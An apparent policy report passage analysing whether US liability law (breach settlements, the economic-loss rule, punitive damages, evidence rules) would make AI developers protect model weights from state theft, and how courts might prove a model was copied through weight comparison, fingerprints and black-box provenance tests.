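In one respect, the SolarWinds attack is the most like weight theft, because the hackers used the company's own product to attack other people. After breaking into the system SolarWinds used to build its Orion software, they hid malicious code in updates that customers received between March and June 2020. They then broke further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 businesses, according to a White House count cited in Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds' $26 Million Deal in Russian-Hack Suit Gets Final Nod* (2023). A New York Times report cited by SecurityWeek put the total above 250.

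The three best-known legal actions that followed paid these agencies and businesses nothing. Investors brought the first, alleging that SolarWinds had misled them about its security. Judge Pitman let most of it proceed. He found that the investors had adequately alleged "severe recklessness" by the security chief, Timothy Brown, in praising the company's protections, SC Media reported. In *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds*, the investors' law firm, BLB&G, says the shares lost more than $620 million in value. SolarWinds settled for $26 million, about 4% of that, and its insurers paid, according to FedScoop.

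Other shareholders sued SolarWinds's directors on the company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, in 2022, and the state's supreme court upheld the dismissal in 2023. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack, and the password "solarwinds123" was in use until at least November 2019. But under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. A board committee had heard one briefing on cybersecurity, and nobody had told the directors about the password.

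Glasscock also remarked that SolarWinds was the victim of a crime and not the perpetrator, which would be true whether or not the hackers worked for a foreign state. His ruling gives directors a reason to set up a system for reporting risks, but it may also give them a reason to prefer that few reports reach them.

The third action began in October 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief. Among other things, the SEC argued that the company's weak security broke the rules on internal accounting controls. Judge Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024, holding that those rules are about the integrity of financial transactions, not about source code. He let the SEC continue only over a statement on the company's website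 about passwords and access controls.

According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had followed many of the practices described on its website. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it, and on 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case without any payment. In its notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said the decision was a matter of discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

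The investors' claims and what was left of the SEC's case concerned what SolarWinds had said about its security. A company can reduce that sort of liability by being frank about its security, without improving it. SolarWinds had already told investors that it was vulnerable to attacks by states. Anthropic's admission about state attackers would similarly make it harder for investors to claim, after a theft, that they had been misled.

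Customers whose networks the hackers entered might have sued under their contracts. David Springer, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that contract claims were a bigger danger to SolarWinds than negligence claims. He thought federal agencies were unlikely to sue, because the government seemed to be treating the company as a victim. Officials might also see an AI developer as a victim if a rival state stole its weights, particularly if they relied on its models.

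Investors also sued F5, a maker of networking equipment, after it disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had copied source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. Thieves could use such files to attack F5's customers, much as they could use stolen model weights to harm others, but the investors' complaint was again about the share price.

### What the settlements paid

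The table divides each settlement fund by the number of people affected and compares the fund with the defendant's revenue around the time of the settlement.

| Defendant | Settlement | Per person affected | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM and KeyPoint | $63 million | $2.85 | Not applicable |
| Sony Pictures | About $8 million | At most $170 | About 0.1% |
| Anthem | $115 million | $1.45 | About 0.1% |
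| Equifax | $380.5 million | $2.59 | About 11% |
| SolarWinds | $26 million | Paid to investors | About 4% |

Sony's figure per person is high partly because it is based only on the people whose Social Security numbers leaked, while the settlement covered a wider group. Anthem's payment was a record for a data breach when the judge approved it in August 2018, according to Hunton's *Judge Grants Final Approval of Record Data Breach Settlement*.

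Most people affected by the OPM breach received nothing from the settlement. According to Orrick (2022), the government put up $60 million and KeyPoint $3 million, and each valid claim was worth between $700 and $10,000. Claimants had to show that they had spent money or lost paid time because of the breach. About 27,000 people applied and just over 5,000 succeeded, according to Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). They shared $4.8 million, which is about 22 cents for each of the 22.1 million people affected and less than the $7 million that went to their lawyers. The remaining $58.2 million was due to return to the Treasury.

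Barely one victim in 4,000 proved a loss, which seems to support Judge Williams, but that rate also reflects the fact that victims had to prove small expenses from years earlier. Equifax offered easier terms, including $25 an hour for time spent dealing with the breach, and more than 15 million people had filed claims by December 2019. The Federal Trade Commission had advertised a $125 cash payment for people who already had credit monitoring, but the settlement initially capped those payments at a total of $31 million, enough to pay 248,000 people in full.

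Nobody knows how much harm the breaches did, so the fraction recovered is uncertain, but even a small loss per victim would make it low. At the settlement's rate of $25 an hour, Equifax's fund covered 20% of the harm, the threshold in the running example, if the average victim lost 31 minutes and nothing else. If the average loss was greater, the fund covered a smaller share.

That threshold corresponds to a bill of $4 billion, while the five settlements total about $590 million. If the developer expected to pay only as much as Equifax's fund, the security spending would save the developer itself $83 million a year, against a cost of $300 million. The settlements may understate what victims of a stolen model could recover, because courts award far more for deaths and wrecked equipment than for a higher risk of fraud. A thousand deaths would cost $2.1 billion at the September 11 fund's average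 payment of $2.1 million.

These funds were only part of what the defendants paid. Regulators took another $275 million from Equifax in penalties and payments to states. Equifax also agreed to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, or nearly 6% of its revenue each year, and to let an independent assessor audit it. Anthem promised to triple its annual spending on data security for three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Federal Court Approves $115 Million Settlement in Data Breach Litigation*. OPM's largest expense was the ten years of credit monitoring that Congress ordered it to give victims. The contracts were worth up to $756 million, over 150 times what the victims received in cash.

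The security promises may have protected people better than the compensation did. But Equifax's promise was a set of detailed requirements that a judge could enforce. The lawsuit therefore produced the kind of mandate that liability was supposed to make unnecessary, and only after the breach.

### When the victim is a stranger

The people who sued over stolen data had a connection with the defendant that most victims of a stolen model would lack. Sony's employees, for instance, sued over purely financial losses, which negligence law often does not compensate. The judge made an exception because the employees had to give Sony their details to be paid, which created a "special relationship". A hospital attacked with a stolen model could not use that argument against the developer.

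Of the plaintiffs in these cases, the Equifax consumers came closest to being strangers to the company they sued. Most had never chosen to deal with Equifax, and Chief Judge Thrash let them sue for negligence anyway. But Equifax had collected their data and knew exactly who would be at risk if it leaked, whereas an AI developer cannot list the people a thief might attack using stolen weights.

Even the duty to those consumers was uncertain. Equifax had argued that Georgia law did not require it to safeguard personal information, but it reached a binding settlement at the end of March 2019. Seven weeks later, the Supreme Court of Georgia decided *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a case about a spreadsheet of personal details that a state employee had emailed by mistake. The judges rejected the idea of a general duty to others not to create unreasonable risks, so Equifax would have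 had a much stronger defence if it had waited. The Florida judges in the anthrax case took nearly the opposite view, so a claim over stolen weights could depend heavily on which state's law applies.

Strangers have one advantage over customers, who may have signed away some of their rights. In June 2025 a federal appeals court ruled out a class action over the theft of Marriott guest records, which US officials had blamed on China. The guests had joined a loyalty programme whose terms barred them from suing as a group. As the judge in *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation* (2018) pointed out, few people will sue alone over a small loss. Someone who never accepted a developer's terms would not be bound by such a waiver, and a hospital with $50 million of damage could afford to sue alone.

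The hospital would still have to show that the stolen model caused the harm. Equifax had argued that nobody could tell whether a fraud came from its breach or from someone else's. Judge Thrash rejected that argument early in the case because accepting it would create a "perverse incentive": no company would be liable as long as enough breaches occurred. A developer could argue similarly that the attacker might have done the same damage with a freely available model. This would be harder to dismiss, because the hospital may have no evidence of which model the attacker used.

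## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the CrowdStrike outage: who can sue for widely spread harm

If an attacker wrecks a hospital's computers, courts know how to compensate the hospital for the damage. Many others may lose money even though nobody touched their computers, because they can't buy fuel, board a plane or reach a supplier. People in that position sued after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the CrowdStrike outage, but no court appears to have awarded them anything.

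### A pipeline without fuel

Colonial Pipeline's 5,500-mile line carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. In May 2021 criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Colonial shut the line down, and petrol ran short across the eastern states.

Ramon Dickerson and other drivers sued Colonial over the higher prices they paid, alleging that it had neglected its security. A gas station sued on behalf of more than 11,000 others. In its complaint, EZ Mart 1 (2021) said that Colonial had a virtual monopoly in parts of the East Coast and that the stations relied on it for fuel. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial Pipeline Beats Gas Station's Ransomware Shutdown Claims* (2022), the station also alleged that the hackers never reached the systems that run the pipeline, and that Colonial stopped the flow because it wasn't sure it could bill customers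 accurately.

Judge Cohen, a federal judge in Georgia, dismissed both suits in the summer of 2022. He held that Colonial had no duty to the drivers to keep operating through the attack, and that failing to meet industry security standards would not by itself create such a duty (Privacy World, 2022). He found no duty to the gas station either. Colonial had argued that it could not owe a duty to prevent "economic ripple effects" among people so far removed from its work (Privacy World, 2021).

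A year later, in *Carlos Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (Justia, 2023), the federal appeals court that covers Georgia let a man sue his former employer for negligence after ransomware hackers stole his personal data. The court repeated a warning from Georgia's highest court that tort law is "a rather blunt instrument" for such problems. The employer had held the man's data, whereas Colonial had no dealings with the drivers.

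The drivers' losses were also large in total, though each driver lost very little. The pipeline normally carries about 105 million gallons a day. If prices rose by 10 cents a gallon on that amount of fuel, buyers would pay about $10 million more a day, but someone filling a 15-gallon tank would pay only $1.50 more.

### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers worldwide. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

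Suits against CrowdStrike have struggled too, even though the company had no criminal to blame and nobody doubted that its software had caused the crashes. Victims of a stolen model would have neither advantage, so their suits would probably be harder to win.

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company owed less than $10 million and asked why other airlines had recovered much faster, Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). But Delta's contract with CrowdStrike probably caps the damages in the single-digit millions, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against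 CrowdStrike*. Such a cap would limit Delta to less than 2% of its loss even if it wins. The parties were still gathering evidence in spring 2026.

Passengers, who had no such contract, sued CrowdStrike for the cost of replacement flights, hotels and Uber rides, and for lost wages. Judge Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, who had also heard the SolarWinds investors' case, dismissed their suit in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025). A federal statute, the Airline Deregulation Act, bars state-law claims related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and he held that it also protects an airline's suppliers. He reasoned that liability would lead security suppliers to change their practices and charge airlines more, which economists would call the purpose of liability.

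The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). An AI developer that sells nothing to airlines would find it harder to use the Act, because Pitman relied on how central CrowdStrike's services were to the airlines' own.

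Shareholders have done no better. Pitman dismissed their fraud suit in January 2026 but allowed them to file an amended complaint. He found that only two of the statements they challenged could have been misleading, and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026). In March, a Delaware court dismissed related suits against CrowdStrike's directors and officers.

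Some compensation has been paid out of court. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike said that it had offered settlements to certain customers, that the total was immaterial and that its insurers would cover all of it. After insurance, the company spent about $18 million that quarter on legal and other costs of the outage. United Airlines may have received more, since its own insurer now refuses to pay, saying that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

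### Losing money without being damaged

Without the Act, the passengers would probably have faced the economic-loss rule, which Colonial also invoked. People usually can't recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's negligence under this rule, but those who suffer bodily injury or property damage can claim for that harm and for the income they lose as a result.

The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which delayed the ship's return to work by two weeks. The company that had hired the ship sued for its lost profits, and the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the company didn't own the propeller. The Maritime Executive reported that, after a cargo ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, a federal judge relied on *Robins* to dismiss most of the remaining claims, many of them from businesses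 that lost money while the port was closed. Shipping companies that had to stop work after a 2019 chemical spill near Houston also lost, according to ELR's *Munoz v. Intercontinental Terminals Co., L.L.C* (2023).

Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the best-known reason for the rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". When a pipeline closes, gas stations lose sales, then so do the shops whose customers stay at home, and then those shops' suppliers. Requiring physical damage is a crude but clear way to limit who can sue.

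Economists add that one firm's loss is often another's gain. A station with no fuel loses customers to a station that still has some, and stranded passengers buy tickets from a rival airline. If Colonial had to compensate everyone who lost, with no credit for what others gained, it would pay for more harm than society suffered. This is a good reason to discount such losses but not to ignore them, since a delayed surgery or a week without work benefits nobody.

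Some courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue a railway over a chemical accident that forced the evacuation of the airline's terminal, because the railway could have foreseen harm to this particular airline. But in 2019, California's highest court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a leak at a gas storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California decision would matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the state.

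If an attacker used a stolen model to black out a city, the power company could claim for its burnt-out transformers, and a restaurant could perhaps claim for spoiled food. An office that closed for a week but suffered no physical damage would probably get nothing. A hospital might try to claim for damage to its computers, but it is unclear whether a computer counts as damaged property if it works again once its software is repaired.

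Ramakrishnan wants judges to widen the duty of care to cover some economic injuries, where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. If courts extended that duty to a stolen model that emptied bank accounts on a thief's orders, the account holders could sue. The change would do little for people harmed indirectly.

### Class actions, nuisance and market shares

A class action lets one claimant sue for everyone in the same position, so even a loss of $1.50 becomes worth litigating. It would suit the victims of a worm that did similar damage to a million home computers. But it only combines claims that people already have. Both Colonial suits were proposed class actions, and they failed because the plaintiffs had no right to sue individually.

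A public nuisance claim comes closer to filling the gap. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as clean water or a passable road, and governments can sue to stop it or to recover the cost of fixing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) let school districts and local governments bring such claims against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snapchat, calling public nuisance a "flexible mechanism".

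The Colonial drivers also tried public nuisance, and lost partly because they had no private or common right to buy petrol at the pump, according to Law360's *Dickerson v. CDPQ Colonial Partners, L.P. et al*. A government suing over a poisoned water supply would have a much better claim, but in many states it couldn't recover the cost of ordinary public services such as police and firefighters from the wrongdoer. Some courts also require the defendant to have controlled the source of the harm, as in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Parris v. 3M Company et al* (2022), a case about polluted water. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 partly because the company no longer controlled its opioids once it had sold them. A developer doesn't control a stolen copy either, although a government could answer that the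 developer controlled the weights while it was guarding them badly.

Market-share liability deals with a different problem, where the victim can't tell which of several companies did the harm. The Supreme Court of California created it in 1980 in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES, and nobody knew whose pills her mother had taken. The court held that if Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took.

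Market-share liability could help a hospital if spies had stolen models from three developers and any of the three models could have been used in an attack. But the DES makers sold the same formula in known quantities, whereas AI models differ and there are no public figures on how often thieves use each one. The hospital would also recover less if some attacks used freely available models whose publishers owed nothing. If half of them did, it could recover at most half its loss. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers, because guns are not interchangeable and some manufacturers' sales practices created more risk than others'. Developers' security also differs, and a rule that ignored those differences would give each developer less reason to improve its own.

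### Harms without a price or a plaintiff

These methods help only if a court can measure the harm in money and someone is entitled to claim compensation for it. Many of the things a state might do with a stolen model fail at least one of those conditions.

| Harm | Who could sue | Measure of damages | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an attack traced to the model | Families of the dead | Lost earnings, medical bills and grief or loss of company, depending on the state | The developer blames the thief |
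| Damaged computers and equipment | Their owners | Repairs, plus income lost because of the damage | A crashed or locked computer may not count as damaged |
| Lost income without damage | Businesses and workers | Lost profits and wages | The economic-loss rule |
| Espionage | The company or person spied on | The value of a trade secret, or nothing settled for a state secret | Victims may never find out |
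| Faster weapons research | Nobody until someone uses the weapon | None before then | Years pass, and many others contribute to the weapon |
| Influence operations | People the campaign defames or defrauds | Their own losses | No voter can claim damages for a distorted election |
| Lost military advantage | At most the government | Perhaps the cost of regaining the lead | Negligence law does not treat it as an injury |

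The US government has had little success recovering military losses under ordinary negligence law. In *United States v. Standard Oil* (1947), it sued an oil company whose truck had injured a soldier, seeking less than $200 for his hospital bill and his pay while he was unfit for duty. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and left the matter to Congress, which passed a law in 1962 that let the government recover such medical costs. Congress could likewise let the government sue over stolen weights, but it would have to specify how to value a lost lead in weapons research.

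In the running example, suppose the $20 billion of harm to outsiders consists of $3 billion for deaths and injuries, $3 billion for damaged equipment, $6 billion for lost income without physical damage, and $8 billion for espionage, weapons research, influence operations and lost military advantage. Victims could recover damages only for the first two categories, so a developer that lost every lawsuit would still pay for only 30% of the harm.

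The developer would not lose every lawsuit. The earlier calculation for thieves and later holders gave a recovery fraction of 40%, assuming the law compensated every loss. If only 30% of each group's harm is compensable, the fraction drops to 12%, below the 20% needed to justify spending $300 million on security. Without the economic-loss rule's limit on claims for lost profits, the fraction would be 24%, and the developer would spend the money.

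The split is invented, and the real one would depend on the thief. A criminal group would mostly cause harm that someone can sue over, such as wrecked computers. A state might use the model only for spying and research, and then the developer might owe almost nothing. Liability may therefore give developers more reason to keep out criminals than to keep out the states that most worry governments.

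### Punitive damages for a near miss

Ordinary damages give a developer no reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay for. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes charging developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer created. His example is a system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Weil wrote about developers' decisions to train and deploy models, but the idea would work in much the same way for a decision to guard a model badly.

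Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion, including its insurance, and its weak security could lead to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. It would never pay the other $480 billion. Suppose a smaller incident, in which somebody uses the stolen model to do $50 million of damage to a clinic, is 40 times as likely. Adding $12 billion of punitive damages to the clinic's award would raise the developer's expected payments enough to make up for the shortfall, since 40 × 12 = 480.

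If the smaller incident were only ten times as likely, the award would have to be $48 billion, more than the developer has. Even taking everything it owned each time would cover only about $200 billion of the $480 billion. Weil similarly argues that with 1,000 "warning shots" for each catastrophe, punitive damages can address harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

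In the United States, the Constitution would probably cap the clinic's award far below the money available. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. In the example, nine times the compensation is $450 million. Multiplying that by 40 gives $18 billion, less than 4% of the $480 billion.

The Court has allowed much higher ratios where the conduct could have done far more harm than it did. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that the potential harm must be harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Jurors may consider the danger to others only in judging how badly the defendant behaved. A clinic could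 never have lost $480 billion, so Weil's proposal conflicts almost directly with this decision.

State law is also an obstacle. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, proven by clear and convincing evidence. A developer that did its best to keep out a foreign intelligence service would not owe them. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so premiums would not reflect them and the developer would have to estimate the risk itself.

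A legislature could avoid some of these problems by replacing the damages with a fine, although the Constitution also limits fines. But somebody would still have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that had not happened. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods for this, and Pigou's tax would require nearly the same estimate.

Weight theft by a state may also produce very few smaller cases. A state that wants a stolen model for weapons research, or for sabotage in a future war, has good reason not to use it to attack a clinic, because the attack might reveal the theft. If the developer discovers the theft before anyone has suffered harm, nobody has standing to claim damages. Most of the smaller cases would therefore involve theft by criminals, and punitive damages would improve security against states only where the precautions that stop criminals also stop states.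 Punitive damages would also give developers another reason not to look for thefts.

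## Copied AI models: proving who took a model and which model did the harm

A hospital that sues over equipment wrecked with a stolen model has to show that the attack used the weights stolen from the developer. The developer, an intelligence agency or the attacker holds most of the evidence, and none of them has much reason to share it.

### Four links to prove

The hospital's full case would have four parts:

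1. Somebody took the developer's weights.
2. A particular state was behind the theft.
3. The model the attacker used came from those weights.
4. That model made the harm possible.

A court might not require the plaintiff to name the state that took the weights. The people who sued OPM named no attacker, and a developer that left its weights unguarded was careless whoever took them. But the thief's identity affects which precautions could have worked, what harm the developer should have foreseen and sometimes whether an insurer pays. Knowing it also helps the plaintiff link the theft to the attack. If Russia took the weights and Iran attacked the hospital, the hospital has to explain how Iran got a copy.

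The hospital must show that each fact it relies on is more likely than not to be true. Jurors usually consider these facts one at a time, so they could find for the hospital if they think each of its four facts is 60% likely. If the facts are independent, though, the chance that all four are true is only 13%.

The hospital needs enough facts to make its claim plausible, or a federal judge will dismiss the claim before the developer has to hand over any documents. If neither the developer nor the government has disclosed a theft, the hospital probably can't meet that standard.

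It would also need expert witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert probably used a reliable method and applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards exist for using it, and whether the field accepts it. California's state courts require general acceptance before they admit a new scientific technique, which could be a serious obstacle in a field this young. According to *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), existing tests for copied models are vulnerable to false claims or to tampering with the weights, or produce too many false matches.

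### Advisories, indictments and convictions

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A distiller can buy access to the original model or get it through false accounts, but it never holds the weights.

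The agencies claimed that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They were much less specific about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

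A similar advisory about stolen weights would help the hospital, but less than a conviction would.

| Document | How sure its makers had to be | Use in a civil suit against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No fixed standard | A judge may admit its factual findings as a public record, unless the developer shows that they are untrustworthy |
| Indictment | A grand jury found probable cause, usually after hearing only the prosecutors | Generally not evidence that the accused did it |
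| Conviction after a trial | A jury had no reasonable doubt | Evidence of every fact the verdict depended on, though the developer can dispute it |

The developer's best objection to an advisory would be that nobody can check its secret sources. The hospital would have to persuade the judge that the agencies' methods were sound without being able to describe them.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, illustrates how much harder it is to prove a state's involvement than a theft. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, and apparently did not include weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted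 him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

Judge Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. The thief only has to intend or know that such a government will benefit, and the judge thought prosecutors had failed to prove even that. He wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

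Ding received a prison sentence of a year less a day and has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), a step that did not require a jury verdict.

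If somebody had used Google's files to hurt people and the victims had sued Google, Ding's theft convictions would be good evidence that he took the files. His appeal would not make the convictions inadmissible. His acquittal on the espionage counts would not prove that China had no part in the theft, because a civil jury needs much less certainty than a criminal one. But if the victims had no more evidence of a link to Chinese officials than the prosecutors did, they would probably fail to prove that link even by the civil standard.

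This was also a relatively easy case because Google detected the copying and testified about it, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes, and the FBI could arrest Ding in California. By contrast, the Chinese officers charged over the Equifax breach have apparently never stood trial. For most thefts by state hackers, the best official evidence will therefore be an advisory or an indictment.

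### Secret evidence and immune states

The US government may know from intercepted messages who stole the weights, but it can keep that evidence out of court under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It can claim the privilege even in a suit between private parties. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men said that the CIA had flown them abroad for torture, and sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five because it saw no way to try the case without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

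The privilege could deprive the hospital of its evidence of who took the weights. A judge might also dismiss the whole suit if the developer needed secret evidence for its defence, for instance to show that nobody could have stopped the attackers' method.

The hospital could try suing the foreign state, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes states immune from most suits in American courts. The Act has an exception for injuries and property damage in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. A federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A state that attacked a hospital from its own territory could make the same argument.

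The foreign state's immunity does not protect the developer, but it leaves the hospital with no practical way to make the state hand over its model for testing.

### How to recognise a copied model

Researchers can test whether one model descends from another in three main ways. They can compare the models' weights, look for a fingerprint that the developer planted in advance, or compare the models' answers.

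Weight comparison relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers, and that further training rarely removes every trace of them. In Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, the comparison uses the units inside a layer, each of which has its own row of weights. The units have no natural order, so if two models started separately, unit 7 in one has no reason to resemble unit 7 in the other. The test has five steps:

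1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to every unit in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
5. Calculate how often two unrelated models would follow the order at least that closely by luck. This figure is the p-value.

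Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent was originally trained on.

A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, which does not change what the model does. The researchers therefore built a second test that matches the corresponding units and then measures how similar they are. It recognised every related pair they tried, even after they retrained entire layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact p-value. Zhang and colleagues instead use singular values, which summarise a grid of weights and stay the same when somebody reorders its rows. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to a different part of the model.

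These comparisons would also help the hospital rule out distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as unrelated to the model it learned from. A match would therefore mean that somebody had the weights themselves, although it would not show whether they came from the developer, a cloud company or an outside tester. However, an expert needs the suspect model's weights to make the comparison. The expert could get them if the thief published the model or the police seized a server, but not from a state that kept its copy at home.

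An investigator can check a suspect model for an embedded fingerprint without access to its weights. Before any theft, the developer trains the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt. The investigator later sends the suspect model that prompt and looks for the answer. *KinGuard* (2026) trained models on a family of related texts, then gave them the beginning of a text and compared their continuations with the original. After further training on three common datasets, the fingerprint still showed up 69%, 98% and 100% of the time.

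Most of this research assumes that the developer is the one accusing someone of copying. In a suit by the hospital, the developer is the defendant, and it holds both the original weights and the secret prompt. A judge can order the developer to give both to an expert, but the developer can't add a fingerprint to a copy that has already been stolen.

Black-box tests also need no weights from the suspect model, because the investigator only has to send it prompts and read its answers. They rely on the observation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) that a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, often answers much as its parent does. An investigator can give the same prompts to the suspect and the developer's model, count how often their answers match, and check whether unrelated models match less often. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*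 (2025) describes a refinement that searches for prompts on which the original model has unusual preferences between words. In tests on five original models and about 700 suspects, it found most of the true descendants with almost no false matches. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that allows for several ancestors. With the error level set at 5%, it had a coverage rate of 96% when two of 50 candidates were true relatives.

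A model stolen by a state that wanted to hide the theft would be harder to identify than these suspect models. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only text replies from the suspect model, assumes that nobody has altered that model to detect the test prompts or change its answers to them. A state could make both changes, or never let outsiders use the model.

A black-box match is also weaker evidence of theft, because distillation makes models answer alike too. Developers may be able to tell distillation from theft by marking their outputs in a way that a model trained on them picks up. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.01 for its method, against 0.09 for earlier ones at the same output quality. Finding such a mark in the attacker's model would help a developer accused of losing its weights, because it would suggest that the attacker distilled the model instead.

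Jurors could easily misread these error rates. Suppose investigators check 500 models, one of which is the stolen copy, using a test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. They should expect about five false matches as well as the true one, so any match has only about a one in six chance of being right. The hospital would need other evidence pointing to the same model, or a test with a far lower error rate.

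### Whether Huawei's Pangu came from Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 suggests how experts might argue about such a test in court. A group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei had presented as its own work, from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Nobody had to steal Qwen's weights, because Alibaba had published them, and anyone could examine both models.

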